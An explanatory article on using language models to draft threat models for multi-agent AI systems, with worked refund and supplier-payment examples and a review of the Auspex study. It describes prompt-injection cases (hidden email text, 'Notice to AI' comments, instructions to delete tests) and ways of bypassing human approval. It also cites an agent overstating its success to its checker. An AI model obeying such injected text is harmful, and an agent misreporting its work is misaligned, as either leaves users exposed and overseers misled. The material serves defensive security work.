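# Using generative AI to list the threats to a multi-agent system, and having experts check the list

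## What threat modelling is, and what changes when the system is made of AI agents

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find what could go wrong and deciding how to respond, preferably before anyone attacks. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to the 1960s and 1970s, when governments and companies began sharing computers and had to keep intruders out. The resulting threat model contains a description of the system, a list of threats, and a planned response to each. Some security teams now ask a language model to write the first draft of the list.

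The system under study may contain AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose the next step and tools such as a database, an email account or a payment service to carry it out. Several agents that pass messages, share memory or hand work to one another form a multi-agent system.

### The four questions

Practitioners commonly organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well enough? According to Tufts University's page on the method, the security consultant Adam Shostack introduced them in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives his own wording, in which the last question refers to "a good job". The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners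 including Shostack, uses "a good enough job". The weaker wording is more honest, since nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete.

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents. An intake agent reads customers' emails, a policy agent looks up the refund rules in a memory that all three can read and write, and a payments agent sends the money. The team answers the first question by drawing this arrangement and writing down what each part does.

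One thing that can go wrong is that a customer writes in white text at the bottom of an email that the refund limit no longer applies, and the intake agent treats the sentence as an instruction. Security people call this prompt injection. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, gives four options for responding to a threat: eliminate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The shop could stop automatic payments, cap them at fifty euros, buy fraud insurance, or write off the occasional loss. For the last question, W3C recommends publishing the draft threat model and inviting outsiders to improve it. The document alone cannot settle that question, because it doesn't show the threats that nobody thought of.

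In W3C's terms, a threat is a circumstance, event or action that could have a bad effect, and a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to cause that effect. Risk also takes into account how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. In the shop, the threat is that a stranger gets money by writing instructions into an email, and the vulnerability is that the intake agent cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from a customer's text. A fifty-euro cap would make the risk much smaller without changing the threat or the vulnerability.

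### Diagrams, boundaries and checklists

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves among them. The shop's diagram would have a customer, three agents, a memory and a bank, with an arrow for every email, lookup and payment order. A trust boundary marks where data and requests should be checked before anyone relies on them. One runs between the customer's mailbox and the intake agent, because anyone can email the shop. W3C recommends giving every element a short identifier and a dictionary entry, so that each threat on the list can be linked to the part it affects.

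STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types whose initials form its name. Crossman and colleagues trace it to a 1999 paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg.

| Threat type | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider's program poses as the policy agent |
| Tampering | Someone alters a refund order on its way to the payments agent |
| Repudiation | The payments agent keeps no log, so nobody can prove who ordered a refund |
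| Information disclosure | One customer's email reaches another customer |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails keeps real claims from getting through |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer gains a manager's right to approve refunds |

A team can check each element of the diagram for all six types of threat, follow the arrows and examine each exchange, or take one type at a time and look for where it applies. W3C describes all three approaches without ranking them.

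An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and breaks it into the steps that would achieve it. For example, "get an undeserved refund" branches into deceiving the intake agent, changing the stored refund rule or stealing an employee's login, and each branch divides again. Because the tree follows a goal across the whole system, it can reveal a threat that needs several steps in several places, which is easy to miss when examining one element at a time.

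### What agents add

*Agentic AI* (2025), by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, describes STRIDE and similar methods as based on traditional vulnerabilities and needing to be extended for AI. Huang (2025) proposed one such extension, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* because older methods do not always capture how agents behave. MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers, from the underlying model up to the wider environment where agents meet, and looks for threats within and between them.

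Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes the usual procedure, in which an analyst splits the system into components, finds the trust boundaries and applies a checklist, usually STRIDE, at each one. This suits software whose parts do the same thing every time and whose permissions are set in a configuration file, but it is harder to apply to AI agents.

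Agents, by contrast, act with permissions that someone has delegated to them. The shop's intake agent has no right to move money, but it may ask the payments agent, which does. OWASP uses an old name, the "confused deputy", for the resulting weakness, in which someone tricks a program into using rights that they lack themselves. With several agents, the chain gets longer. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes an attack in which outside content enters the system, passes through agents that trust one another and reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it. An analyst who checks every boundary for a caller gaining a right it lacks may find nothing, because every caller is entitled to make its call. The problem shows only when someone traces the payment order back to the customer,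 who had no right to spend the shop's money.

An agent's memory outlasts the conversation that filled it. In an OWASP scenario close to the shop's, an attacker gets a false refund policy into the memory that customer-service agents share, and the other agents keep applying it. The false entry may come from an agent that is allowed to write there, uses its normal route and stores a well-formed sentence. An access check would then miss the tampering, because it looks for unauthorised writes. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks by the company's own testers, reports that one successful injection is enough, because the agent carries the planted instruction into later sessions. A data flow diagram has no time axis, so an attack that someone plants on Monday and exploits in March appears there as two unremarkable arrows.

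Agents may also act on a message simply because another agent sent it. A digital signature can show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but not whether the message is true. W3C makes this point about website certificates, and it applies equally to agents. In an example from OWASP, an agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and the agents after it confirm the mistake and act on it, without any spoofing or tampering. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds a case with no outside attacker, in which an agent overstates its success to the agent that checks its work so that the work won't be undone. Adding more checkers helps less if they run on the same model or read the same sources, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, their agreement is then not independent evidence.

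Finally, the same input can produce different outputs from run to run, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* gives as a reason why agents are hard to predict. *Agentic Risk Factors*, a page based on OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems, shows how the variation compounds: a different answer from the model leads to a different retrieval, then a different tool call, then a different audit trail. With fixed software, a team can test a path and rely on the result until someone changes the code, but a successful run of an agent system is evidence only about that run. The system diagram may also change, since some systems create new agents, reroute messages and pass on permissions while they are working.

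How much a competent STRIDE user would miss is less certain than the newer methods suggest. STRIDE's six categories are broad enough that an experienced analyst can file poisoned memory under tampering and a hijacked handoff under elevation of privilege. But nothing in the checklist prompts the analyst to look along the chain of agents or forward in time. This argument is based on how the checklist works, not on measurements of what STRIDE users overlook in practice.

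The opposite mistake is to blame interaction for everything that goes wrong among agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish flaws that would persist if the agents worked separately from flaws that connecting them creates or worsens. They propose testing for this by removing the connection and seeing whether the failure remains. They add that connecting agents can also reduce risk. They collected a good deal of evidence on harmful influence spreading between agents and on groups reaching manipulated decisions, but little on agents gradually steering one another's goals or starving one another of resources.

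They also want every threat model to state the attacker's position: outside the system, at the user's keyboard, inside as one of the agents, or in control of a shared part such as the memory. W3C leaves attackers out of its diagrams because, in its view, detailed guesses about them bias the analysis. A team can follow both approaches by leaving attackers out of the diagram and stating the position each attacker needs in the list of threats. This is worth doing for a multi-agent system because a team used to ordinary software may not consider that one of its own agents could be the attacker.

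### The public lists

A team can start from an existing list of threats. OWASP's *Agentic AI* is the base of its family of documents on agents. The current version, 1.1 of December 2025, lists seventeen numbered threats, from memory poisoning (T1) to supply chain compromise (T17), and guides the reader through questions such as whether the agent relies on stored memory. Revision has left an inconsistency in the document. The text still says that OWASP has introduced no new threat for the supply chain, but a table a few pages later lists one.

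OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, dated 23 April 2025, applies that taxonomy to systems of several agents. OWASP's page still offered version 1.0 in November 2026, so the guide is older than the current version of the taxonomy. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared OWASP's coverage with research on multi-agent security and proposed seventeen more classes of threat, of which they rated ten as absent from that coverage and seven as partly covered. In one, a task's meaning slowly drifts as agents pass it down a line. In another, an attacker splits a forbidden job among agents that each behave acceptably alone.

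These additions come with one-line scenarios and are based more on what could happen than on what has happened. It can also be unclear whether a threat is missing from OWASP's list or just worded differently. For example, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say that OWASP's delegation threats leave out inherited roles, but OWASP's current entry on privilege compromise mentions dynamic role inheritance.

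OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and was still the one on OWASP's site in late November 2026. OWASP (2025) credits more than a hundred experts with its development. The entries run from the hijacking of an agent's goal (ASI01) to rogue agents (ASI10). In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the risks are not theoretical, and they cite a named incident for six of the ten. The four entries without a named incident include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, the two that belong most clearly to multi-agent systems. Those risks may still be real, but a reviewer should not assume that every entry in the Top 10 is backed by the same amount of evidence.

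The newest OWASP document in the group, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, appeared on 10 November 2026. It is a guide for builders and defenders that covers secure architecture, identity and access controls, protection while the system runs, and assurance testing, so it is more useful for the third of the four questions than for the second.

Microsoft's list has changed most visibly with experience. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first version in April 2025, which was based largely on interviews, threat modelling across companies and early operational experience. Version 2.0, released in June 2026, adds seven categories after testers spent twelve months attacking deployed systems. These include inter-agent trust escalation, where a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that the coordinating agent never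 verifies, and session context contamination, where an attacker introduces something early in a long session that biases later steps. The testers most consistently exploited ways to bypass human approval, for instance by tiring people with requests until they approve without checking. Microsoft's announcement describes frequencies in phrases such as "very high" and gives no counts, so it supports only a rough order of concern.

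Other companies also publish lists. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also includes a comparison that rates OWASP's coverage of agents and tools as partial and Cisco's own coverage as full on every dimension. These ratings may be biased because Cisco is assessing its own framework.

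The lists contain different kinds of items. OWASP covers threats in one document and risks in another, Microsoft covers failure modes, and Cisco covers objectives and techniques. A team that merges the lists will get memory poisoning several times under different names, and W3C warns that readers find tables of hundreds of threats hard to absorb. It is better to follow Microsoft's advice for its own taxonomy, which is to ask whether each category can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

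### Why teams ask a language model, and why someone has to check

Asking those questions about every category and every part of a system takes a long time. Crossman and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, say the manual process takes weeks to months per system. They say their tool, which turns an architecture diagram or a written description into a table of threats, produces its output in minutes. An expert still has to read that output, so the comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, but the saving on the first draft is large.

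Threat modelling also takes expertise. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls for a diverse team with experts in the subject, which for the refund system means people who understand refunds, security and how agents fail. Bringing them together even once is hard, and they would have to meet again whenever the system changed. With agents, a new tool, a reworded prompt or a replacement model is a change. The Cloud Security Alliance complains of threat models that are out of date as soon as someone writes them. If a draft takes only minutes to produce, a team can redo it when the system changes.

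None of this shows whether the entries are right. Even experts' forecasts need testing. Microsoft says that its year of attacks confirmed some of the predictions behind the first taxonomy and falsified others. A language model adds a further problem, because it writes just as fluently when a threat doesn't fit the system as when it does. For the refund shop, it might write that an attacker could steal the session token the agents share and pose as the payments agent. That entry names an asset and a method and belongs under spoofing, but if the shop's agents share no such token, the threat doesn't exist. An engineer who built the system could quickly remove the entry, but someone who has only the list couldn't tell that it was wrong. Rereading the list also won't show whether it covers the threats that matter most, because the model may have left out an important one, such as the false refund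 rule in the shared memory.

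## Describing the agent system to the model

When a model lists threats to a system, it has only its general knowledge and the description it receives, so any threat it lists to a part the description omits is a guess. Real documentation omits a great deal. In *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026) worked from public reports on FrostyGoop, malware that cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. The reports gave the heating network's rough layout but lacked details an analyst would need to find the way in, such as the firewall rules and the exact position of the remote access gateways. Huang and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs a system from such fragments, and they acknowledge that its results depend on the quality and completeness of what the user supplies.

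### What each kind of input shows

A written description can include facts that are hard to show in a diagram, such as who may instruct an agent and when a person must approve its actions. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent in about a page of text. The agent is the open-source assistant OpenClaw, as a solo developer might use it to help run a booking platform. The description covers the channels through which messages arrive, the agent's tools, its access to the customer database, and a file of live passwords and access keys in its working folder.

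That precision changed Van hamme and colleagues' analysis. They kept the risk of the agent sending customer data to an attacker at "very high", even though the agent's commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without network access. The tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox, so the data can still leave by email. A description that mentioned the sandbox without saying which tools run inside it would have made the risk look lower than it was. Written descriptions can leave out such details because they contain only what their author knew and remembered to mention.

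An architecture diagram shows a system's parts and connections at a glance, and some tools take one as input. *ASTRIDE* (2025), a threat modelling platform for AI agents, passes an image of the diagram to several models, which list threats independently. But a diagram rarely shows permissions or what happens on failure, and models still misread the connections. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, asked models to list every element and connection in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of networks, workflows, circuits and other structures. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on elements but 81.1% on connections, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented ones. If the two errors are about equally common, the model missed roughly one real connection in five. On a set of real-world network-style diagrams, the best score for connections was 68.7%.

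*Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) used diagrams closer to the ones a security team would supply. The best of the eleven models tested answered 70% of the questions correctly, though many of the models were small or old. The models were generally worse at following how a request moves between services than at reading a database layout, which is a problem for anyone using them to trace messages between agents.

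The direction of an arrow matters too, since an agent that can write to a shared memory can do damage that an agent with only read access can't. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, reversed only the arrow in diagrams of software classes, so that the drawing contradicted what the class names suggested. Accuracy fell by 33% on average across eight open models, and GPT-5.4 Mini still showed a 10% gap. The models were relying partly on what is typical instead of reading the diagram.

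A team can avoid some of these errors by giving the model the diagram's source file instead of a picture, as *Overcoming Vision Language Model Challenges in Diagram Understanding* (2025) proposes after preliminary experiments. Marking which parts of the system are AI also helps. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat modelling methods, and the one with its own notation for AI gave the broadest coverage, although all three were weak on agent behaviour.

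Source code shows what the developers built, including permissions that the documentation gets wrong. For an agent system, the code should come with the prompts and tool definitions, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on them. Even then, it won't show which settings someone changed in the live system or how carefully the approver reads. Large codebases are also a problem. In *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025), some components were too long for the model to take in at once, and the more complex diagrams it produced were occasionally illogical. More capacity may not solve this. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), which covers the different task of spotting malicious scripts, models caught nearly all of those under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, and they missed some even when the whole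 file fitted.

Adam Shostack describes another gap in *Adventures in LLM Coding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He had used Claude 3, then a recent model, to write a program that built Spotify playlists for a music festival. He asked the model to help him threat model the program and draw a data flow diagram, and he thought the result looked good. When he moved the files to a new folder, his login stopped working. While fixing it, he found a .cache file that held an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a user's account. The file wasn't in the diagram. He couldn't get the model to mention it or look into the libraries the program relied on, even when he asked specifically.

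This is one person's experience with a model from 2024, and a current coding agent that can open the libraries would have a better chance. Still, a file that appears only when the program runs may not be visible in the code the team wrote. Shostack also admits that, despite his scepticism, he was drawn into thinking the answers were fine.

The most abstract input is a textbook-like account of how multi-agent systems are built. If the account covers memory shared between agents, a model can infer that an attacker may poison that memory, but not who could reach it, through which agent, or what they would gain. Van hamme and colleagues similarly complain that the public catalogues mainly describe classes of issue. In their method, prompt injection is a technique that becomes an attack vector only when the analyst ties it to a place in the system, such as a support email.

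General threats are also hard to check, because an expert can't reject "an attacker may poison the shared memory" as false without a particular system to look at.

### What to record about each agent

Whatever the form of the input, a description of a multi-agent system should answer these questions for every agent:

- Which tools can it call, under which account, and does that account allow reading, writing or both?
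- Who may instruct it, including other agents, and does the identity of the original requester travel with the request?
- What does it remember between tasks, who can write to that memory, and how long do entries last?
- Which messages does it act on without checking them?
- Which actions need a person's approval, and what does that person see?
- What does it do when a tool fails, another agent doesn't answer or the approver is away?
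- Where are its credentials stored, including any temporary copies?

Most of these appear in the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure based on the MAESTRO layers. It treats unverified trust between components as a high-risk point and every channel between agents as a boundary that needs its own controls. It also has the analyst trace each credential from creation to deletion, including cached copies, which might have revealed Shostack's file.

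### An invented example: paying suppliers

In this invented example, a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. Agent A reads supplier emails and picks out invoices and changes to bank details. Agent B keeps a shared supplier record, which all three agents can read and only B can change. Agent C prepares payments, and a finance officer must approve any payment above €5,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
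|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Reads the supplier mailbox; cannot send email | Reads and changes the supplier record | Reads the record; sends payment orders to the bank |
| Who may instruct it | The finance team | The finance team and agent A | The finance team and agent A |
| Memory | None between emails | The record, with each supplier's name, email address and bank account | A copy of the record from its last successful lookup |
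| What it acts on without a check | Invoices and change requests from any sender | Change requests from A | Invoices from A and account numbers in the record |
| Human approval | None | None | Only above €5,000 |
| On failure | Leaves an unreadable email for the finance team | Keeps the old entry | Uses its copy if the record is unavailable; holds a large payment until the officer answers |
| Credentials | Mailbox login | Database login | Bank key, in a settings file |

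The system has five trust boundaries:

- TB1, between outside senders and A. Anyone can write to the mailbox, and nothing checks that an email really comes from the supplier it names.
- TB2, between A and B. B verifies that a change request comes from A, but not that the supplier asked for the change.
- TB3, between the supplier record and C. C uses the stored account number, however long ago it was entered and whoever requested it.
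- TB4, between C and the finance officer. The officer sees the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, but not the original email.
- TB5, between C and the bank. The bank checks C's key and carries out any order that the key permits.

The description also lists as unknown whether the record keeps a supplier's earlier account numbers after a change. If the description omitted this, the model might assume an answer.

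### Confidential designs and hostile text

A description this detailed would also be useful to a thief, who would learn the amount below which nobody checks and where the bank key is. Sending it to an outside provider means relying on that company's security and its rules for keeping and reusing customer data. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the user "trusts the LLM provider". Code can reveal even more than a description. The OpenClaw folder held live database passwords, and a coding agent may read beyond the folder a team has in mind. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code can read files outside the working directory, which is useful for inspecting libraries but also widens what may leave the company.

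Running a model in house avoids involving an outside provider but may lower the quality of the analysis. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 pieces of code, each with one known flaw. When the code had no misleading comments, the five commercial models caught 89–96% of the flaws and the three open models caught 53–72%. Those open models are now old, so the figures don't measure today's gap, but they are a reason to test a candidate model before relying on it.

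The other risk is that the material under analysis may contain text aimed at the model. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the maintainer of the testing library jqwik released a version that prints an instruction to delete the library's tests and code. A terminal hides the line from people, but it remains in the captured output that a coding agent reads. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of "Notice to AI" text, written to persuade an automated reviewer that the code was harmless.

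How well this works is less clear. Thornton added comments falsely claiming that a security team had approved the code, and none of the eight models became significantly worse at finding the flaws. Cloudflare tested seven models on 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and found a larger effect in some cases. Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. When the comments made up less than 1% of a file, average detection fell from 67% to 53%, but such files tend to be large, and models did badly on large files anyway.

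Neither experiment involved threat lists, and Thornton didn't test attackers who refine their comments against a known model. Thornton suggests that code review resists manipulation because a flaw is either in the code or not, and contrasts this with AI reviews of scientific papers, where simple embedded instructions strongly biased the scores. Choosing threats takes judgement, so it may be closer to reviewing papers than to reviewing code.

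The two risks combine when the model has tools. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text can lead a coding agent to fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Aonan Guan and two other researchers used text on code-sharing pages to make AI tools, including a security reviewer, reveal credentials.

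The usual safeguards start with removing passwords, keys and personal data before sending anything, and replacing real names with placeholders that keep the structure intact. The team also uses a provider whose contract limits how long it can keep the material, or runs a model in house. The model works on a read-only copy with only the tools the analysis needs and no network access to other systems, and a person reviews any command before it runs.

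Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before analysis, but Thornton found that this made weaker models miss more flaws. Comments may also be the only place where a developer wrote down who is supposed to approve what. One compromise is to have the model describe the system twice, with and without the comments, and to look into any differences.

### Confirming the description

The system's owner should confirm the description before the model generates any threats. ThreatForest can work in this order, where a scanner reads the code and summarizes it, and a person then corrects the summary. Labeling each statement as confirmed, inferred or unknown helps, because a model that reconstructs a system may fill gaps with what such systems usually have. In the supplier example, it might assume the company checks that the sender's address matches the record, since many companies do. If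 the owner doesn't correct this wrong assumption, the model may never list forged email as a threat.

Owners can also be wrong about their systems. Shostack owned his playlist program and had read its code, but still didn't know about the token file. So someone should also run a normal task on the system and check the description against the files it created, the outside services it contacted and the accounts it used. For the supplier system, that could mean paying a test invoice and looking for copies of C's bank key. The team should repeat this check after every change to the system.

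## Prompting the model to produce candidate threats

After the owner confirms the description, the team uses it to get a list of candidate threats, meaning threats nobody has checked yet. The simplest way is to give a model the description and ask what could go wrong. Other methods split the job into many small requests, add a published list or experts' working knowledge, or spread the work over several models. The methods differ in cost and in the threats they tend to miss, so a team may want to combine them.

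### One open request

With an open request, the model receives the whole system description and answers once. Some early tools did little more than this. The prompts in *STRIDE GPT*, an open-source tool from 2024, briefly told the model what kind of expert to be and what to produce, according to Crossman and colleagues. The current version can also draft a data flow diagram for the user to correct, then add the confirmed diagram to its prompts for threats and attack trees. The user's request can be as simple as supplying a file. In June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, released a preview of a tool that reads design documents or source code and returns STRIDE threats with suggested fixes.

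An open request is quick and covers the whole system at once. In the supplier-payment system, the model can connect an email that reaches agent A with a payment that leaves agent C. The team can also steer the answer. For example, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) had generative AI work from system descriptions, with a particular focus on what happens only among several agents.

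The model's list of threats doesn't show which parts of the system the model assessed. If the list doesn't mention the settings file that holds the bank key, the reader can't tell whether the model assessed the file as safe or never assessed it.

### One request per component and boundary

A more thorough method is to send the same description many times and ask about one part each time. The supplier system has three agents, a shared record and five trust boundaries, so nine requests would cover it. If the team asks about each STRIDE type separately, the number rises to 54. Every part then gets its own answer, even if the model finds no threats, and a reviewer can see which parts have few threats listed or none.

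This works only for parts the team has thought to list. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agent systems, names seven kinds of trust boundary that a team can compare with its own. One lies between an agent's memory and its next session, and the supplier description doesn't list it separately. This boundary matters because agent C keeps a saved copy of the supplier record. If the company corrects a false account number but the record goes offline before C looks it up again, C will use its saved copy and still pay the false account.

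Separate requests also produce duplicates. For example, the model could list a false change of bank details four times, as a threat to the mailbox, agent B, the record and agent C. It may also miss an attack made up of several innocent-looking steps, unless the team adds requests that follow each route from an outside input to a harmful action, such as from the mailbox to the bank.

In a test that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, an open-source code scanner called TITO found nine threats in an assistant with five tools. Four were places where data passed from one component to another without a check. Each looked minor on its own, but the scanner joined them into a path from the user's message to the database, with no check along the way.

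According to the same article, the model selects which tools to call at run time. The requests should therefore cover every crossing that an agent's tools allow, including those with no arrow in the diagram.

### A walk through a published list

The team can also have the model assess whether each entry in a threat taxonomy applies to the system. PILLAR, a privacy tool that Crossman and colleagues review, has a mode in which the model receives the system description and a set of possible threats, then outputs a decision and an explanation for each threat. This can bring up threats that the model wouldn't have listed on its own, and it leaves a record of rejected threats with reasons that an expert can check.

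The weakness of walking through a taxonomy is that it misses threats the taxonomy leaves out. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* compared three methods. One missed prompt injection in all four test processes, and none flagged leakage of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), even though OWASP's list for language model applications includes it.

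MAESTRO gives the search for threats a structure suited to agents. Huang names seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and one another. The analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, goes through each layer's list of threats, adapts those that apply, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers and plants false data in an agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. Ranking the risks, planning responses and monitoring come afterwards.

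The lists are broad enough to produce many irrelevant threats. The ecosystem list, for example, includes manipulated marketplace ratings and attacks on the prices that agents charge, but the supplier system has no marketplace ratings and its agents don't charge prices. The prompt should therefore make clear that the model can answer "no" when a threat doesn't apply.

Agentic Threat Modeling, an open-source project, packages the ten-phase MAESTRO procedure from the previous section so the coding agent Claude Code can run it. The user supplies the business context, components, likely attackers, trust zones and valuable assets. The agent then derives the threats and mitigations, and the user confirms the output of each phase. According to the project's *Changelog* (2026), the agent works through a checklist for every layer, compares the system with known cross-layer patterns and scans for twelve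 threats the project calls blind spots. Finally, it scores the risks and verifies the identifiers it used.

The playbook takes its first fifteen threats from version 1.0 of OWASP's taxonomy and adds its own, numbered T16 to T47. OWASP's current list also has a T16 and a T17, so those numbers may refer to different threats in the two lists.

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Worked Example* applies the procedure to three agents that review code, set up servers and release software. Its first attack path resembles what could happen in the supplier system. Hidden instructions in a proposed code change make the review agent approve it, the other agents trust that approval, and a person then approves the release because every earlier stage looks healthy.

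Some of the labels in the example are less convincing. The example labels a poisoned container image (a packaged program that the system downloads) as memory poisoning, although no agent's memory is involved. Checking that an identifier exists wouldn't catch this mistake.

A model that starts from a taxonomy will probably word its threats in the taxonomy's terms, so it seems better to ask for threats without the taxonomy first, then use it to look for gaps. This is a judgement about how the methods work, not a measured result.

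### Auspex: experts' practice in a chain of prompts

Published lists cover threats common to many systems. Crossman and colleagues wanted to add what JPMorgan Chase's own threat modellers had learned on the job. For Auspex, presented in March 2025, they gathered the team's policies and procedures and the modellers' accounts of their daily work, and wrote this knowledge into the prompts. They call this tradecraft prompting. They have published only simplified versions of the prompts, so another team can copy the structure but would have to supply its own expertise.

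The first stage turns an architecture diagram or a written description into a fuller account of the system. From a diagram, the model writes an architecture description that includes details such as entry points, data flows, security boundaries and outside dependencies. A second prompt uses this text to produce a shorter, more specific summary. A third uses both texts to pick out the features that deserve most attention, and a fourth uses all three results to list the components that the analysis must cover. The user can read and edit the results along the way, which is important because the model may not identify threats to a component missing from the final list.

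In the second stage, the user chooses a role for the model: experienced threat modeller, cloud security analyst or network security analyst. Each role has a prompt with knowledge specific to that job. The model writes a list of threat scenarios. Two separate prompts then classify the scenarios, one by STRIDE type and the other by the properties under attack (confidentiality, integrity or availability).

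The result is a threat matrix with one row per scenario. Row i is (tᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ), where tᵢ is the scenario, cᵢ is the set of properties it threatens, and sᵢ is its set of STRIDE types. For a forged change of bank details, c would include integrity and s would include spoofing and tampering. Auspex can add columns for mitigations and attack techniques.

Auspex applies STRIDE after the model has written the scenarios, so the categories sort the threats rather than guide the search as they would in a checklist walk. A team that copies this design could look for STRIDE categories with no entries and prompt the model again for threats in those categories.

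#### What the bank's experts thought

Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex on eight real banking systems of roughly average size and complexity. Eight experts took part, one per system, and each had already produced a threat model of that system by hand. Auspex received only the architecture diagrams and returned 28 to 35 scenarios per system, 246 in total.

The experts first rated two statements about the whole output on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They agreed that the scenarios were clear and understandable, and mostly agreed that Auspex, combined with human expertise, improved the experience of threat modelling. They then rated on the same scale whether each scenario accurately reflected a realistic threat, and judged whether it was a false positive, meaning a threat that wasn't real or wasn't possible.

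| Is the scenario realistic? | Marked as a false positive | Not marked as a false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 16 | 126 | 142 |
| Neutral | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 66 | 7 | 73 |
| Total | 85 | 161 | 246 |

The experts found 58% of the scenarios realistic and marked 35% as false positives, or about eleven per system. Crossman and colleagues call the results promising, which is fair for a first draft that takes minutes, but finding and removing a third of the entries is still real work for an expert. Experts may have marked sixteen scenarios as both realistic and false positives because the questions were ambiguous, since a threat can be realistic in general but impossible in a particular system.

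The quality of the scenarios also varied between systems. Six of the eight experts said the scenarios were realistic for their systems. The main outlier was a platform that supports other applications, which is not quite the kind of input Auspex was designed for.

Finally, the experts could correct the labels. On one system, they corrected 23% of the individual STRIDE decisions and 3% of the decisions about confidentiality, integrity and availability. On the other seven, they changed nothing. The labels may have been very good, or the experts may have had little interest in correcting them.

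The study didn't compare its threats with those produced by a short, ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show how much the experts' knowledge improved the list. This is a larger gap for anyone choosing a method. Crossman and colleagues were still working on a comparison with STRIDE GPT. They also didn't measure omissions, because the bank's handmade threat models were too different in form to serve as a standard.

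The test used GPT-4-Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced. A current model would probably produce fewer false positives, so the 35% figure is not a good estimate of what a team would get today.

Another way to add expertise is to train the model on examples. Crossman and colleagues describe ThreatModeling-LLM, a tool whose developers used 40 banking systems for extra training and ten for testing. It did better than STRIDE GPT in its developers' evaluation. However, Microsoft's rule-based tool generated the threats in the examples, and experts confirmed them afterwards, so a model trained on them may learn to leave out whatever that tool leaves out.

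### Several models with separate roles

Some tools divide the work among several models or agents. In PILLAR's most elaborate mode, agents with different viewpoints discuss over several rounds whether a threat is relevant, and another model then decides. The discussion is meant to let one agent catch what another has missed, but PILLAR came without a formal evaluation, so it is unclear how often this happens.

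*ASTRIDE* adds a seventh category to STRIDE's six, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context, corrupted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. Image-reading models each list threats from the same diagram, and a reasoning model merges the lists. The reasoning model's prompt contains the other models' predictions and an instruction to assess all seven categories.

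The image-reading models had extra training on about 1,200 artificial diagrams labelled with threats. In a sample system, one model found only prompt injection before this training, but also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use afterwards. This shows that the training taught the model to look for the new category. But the evaluation relies mainly on examples like this one, without expert ratings. The training curves also showed signs of overfitting, so the model may not do as well on new diagrams.

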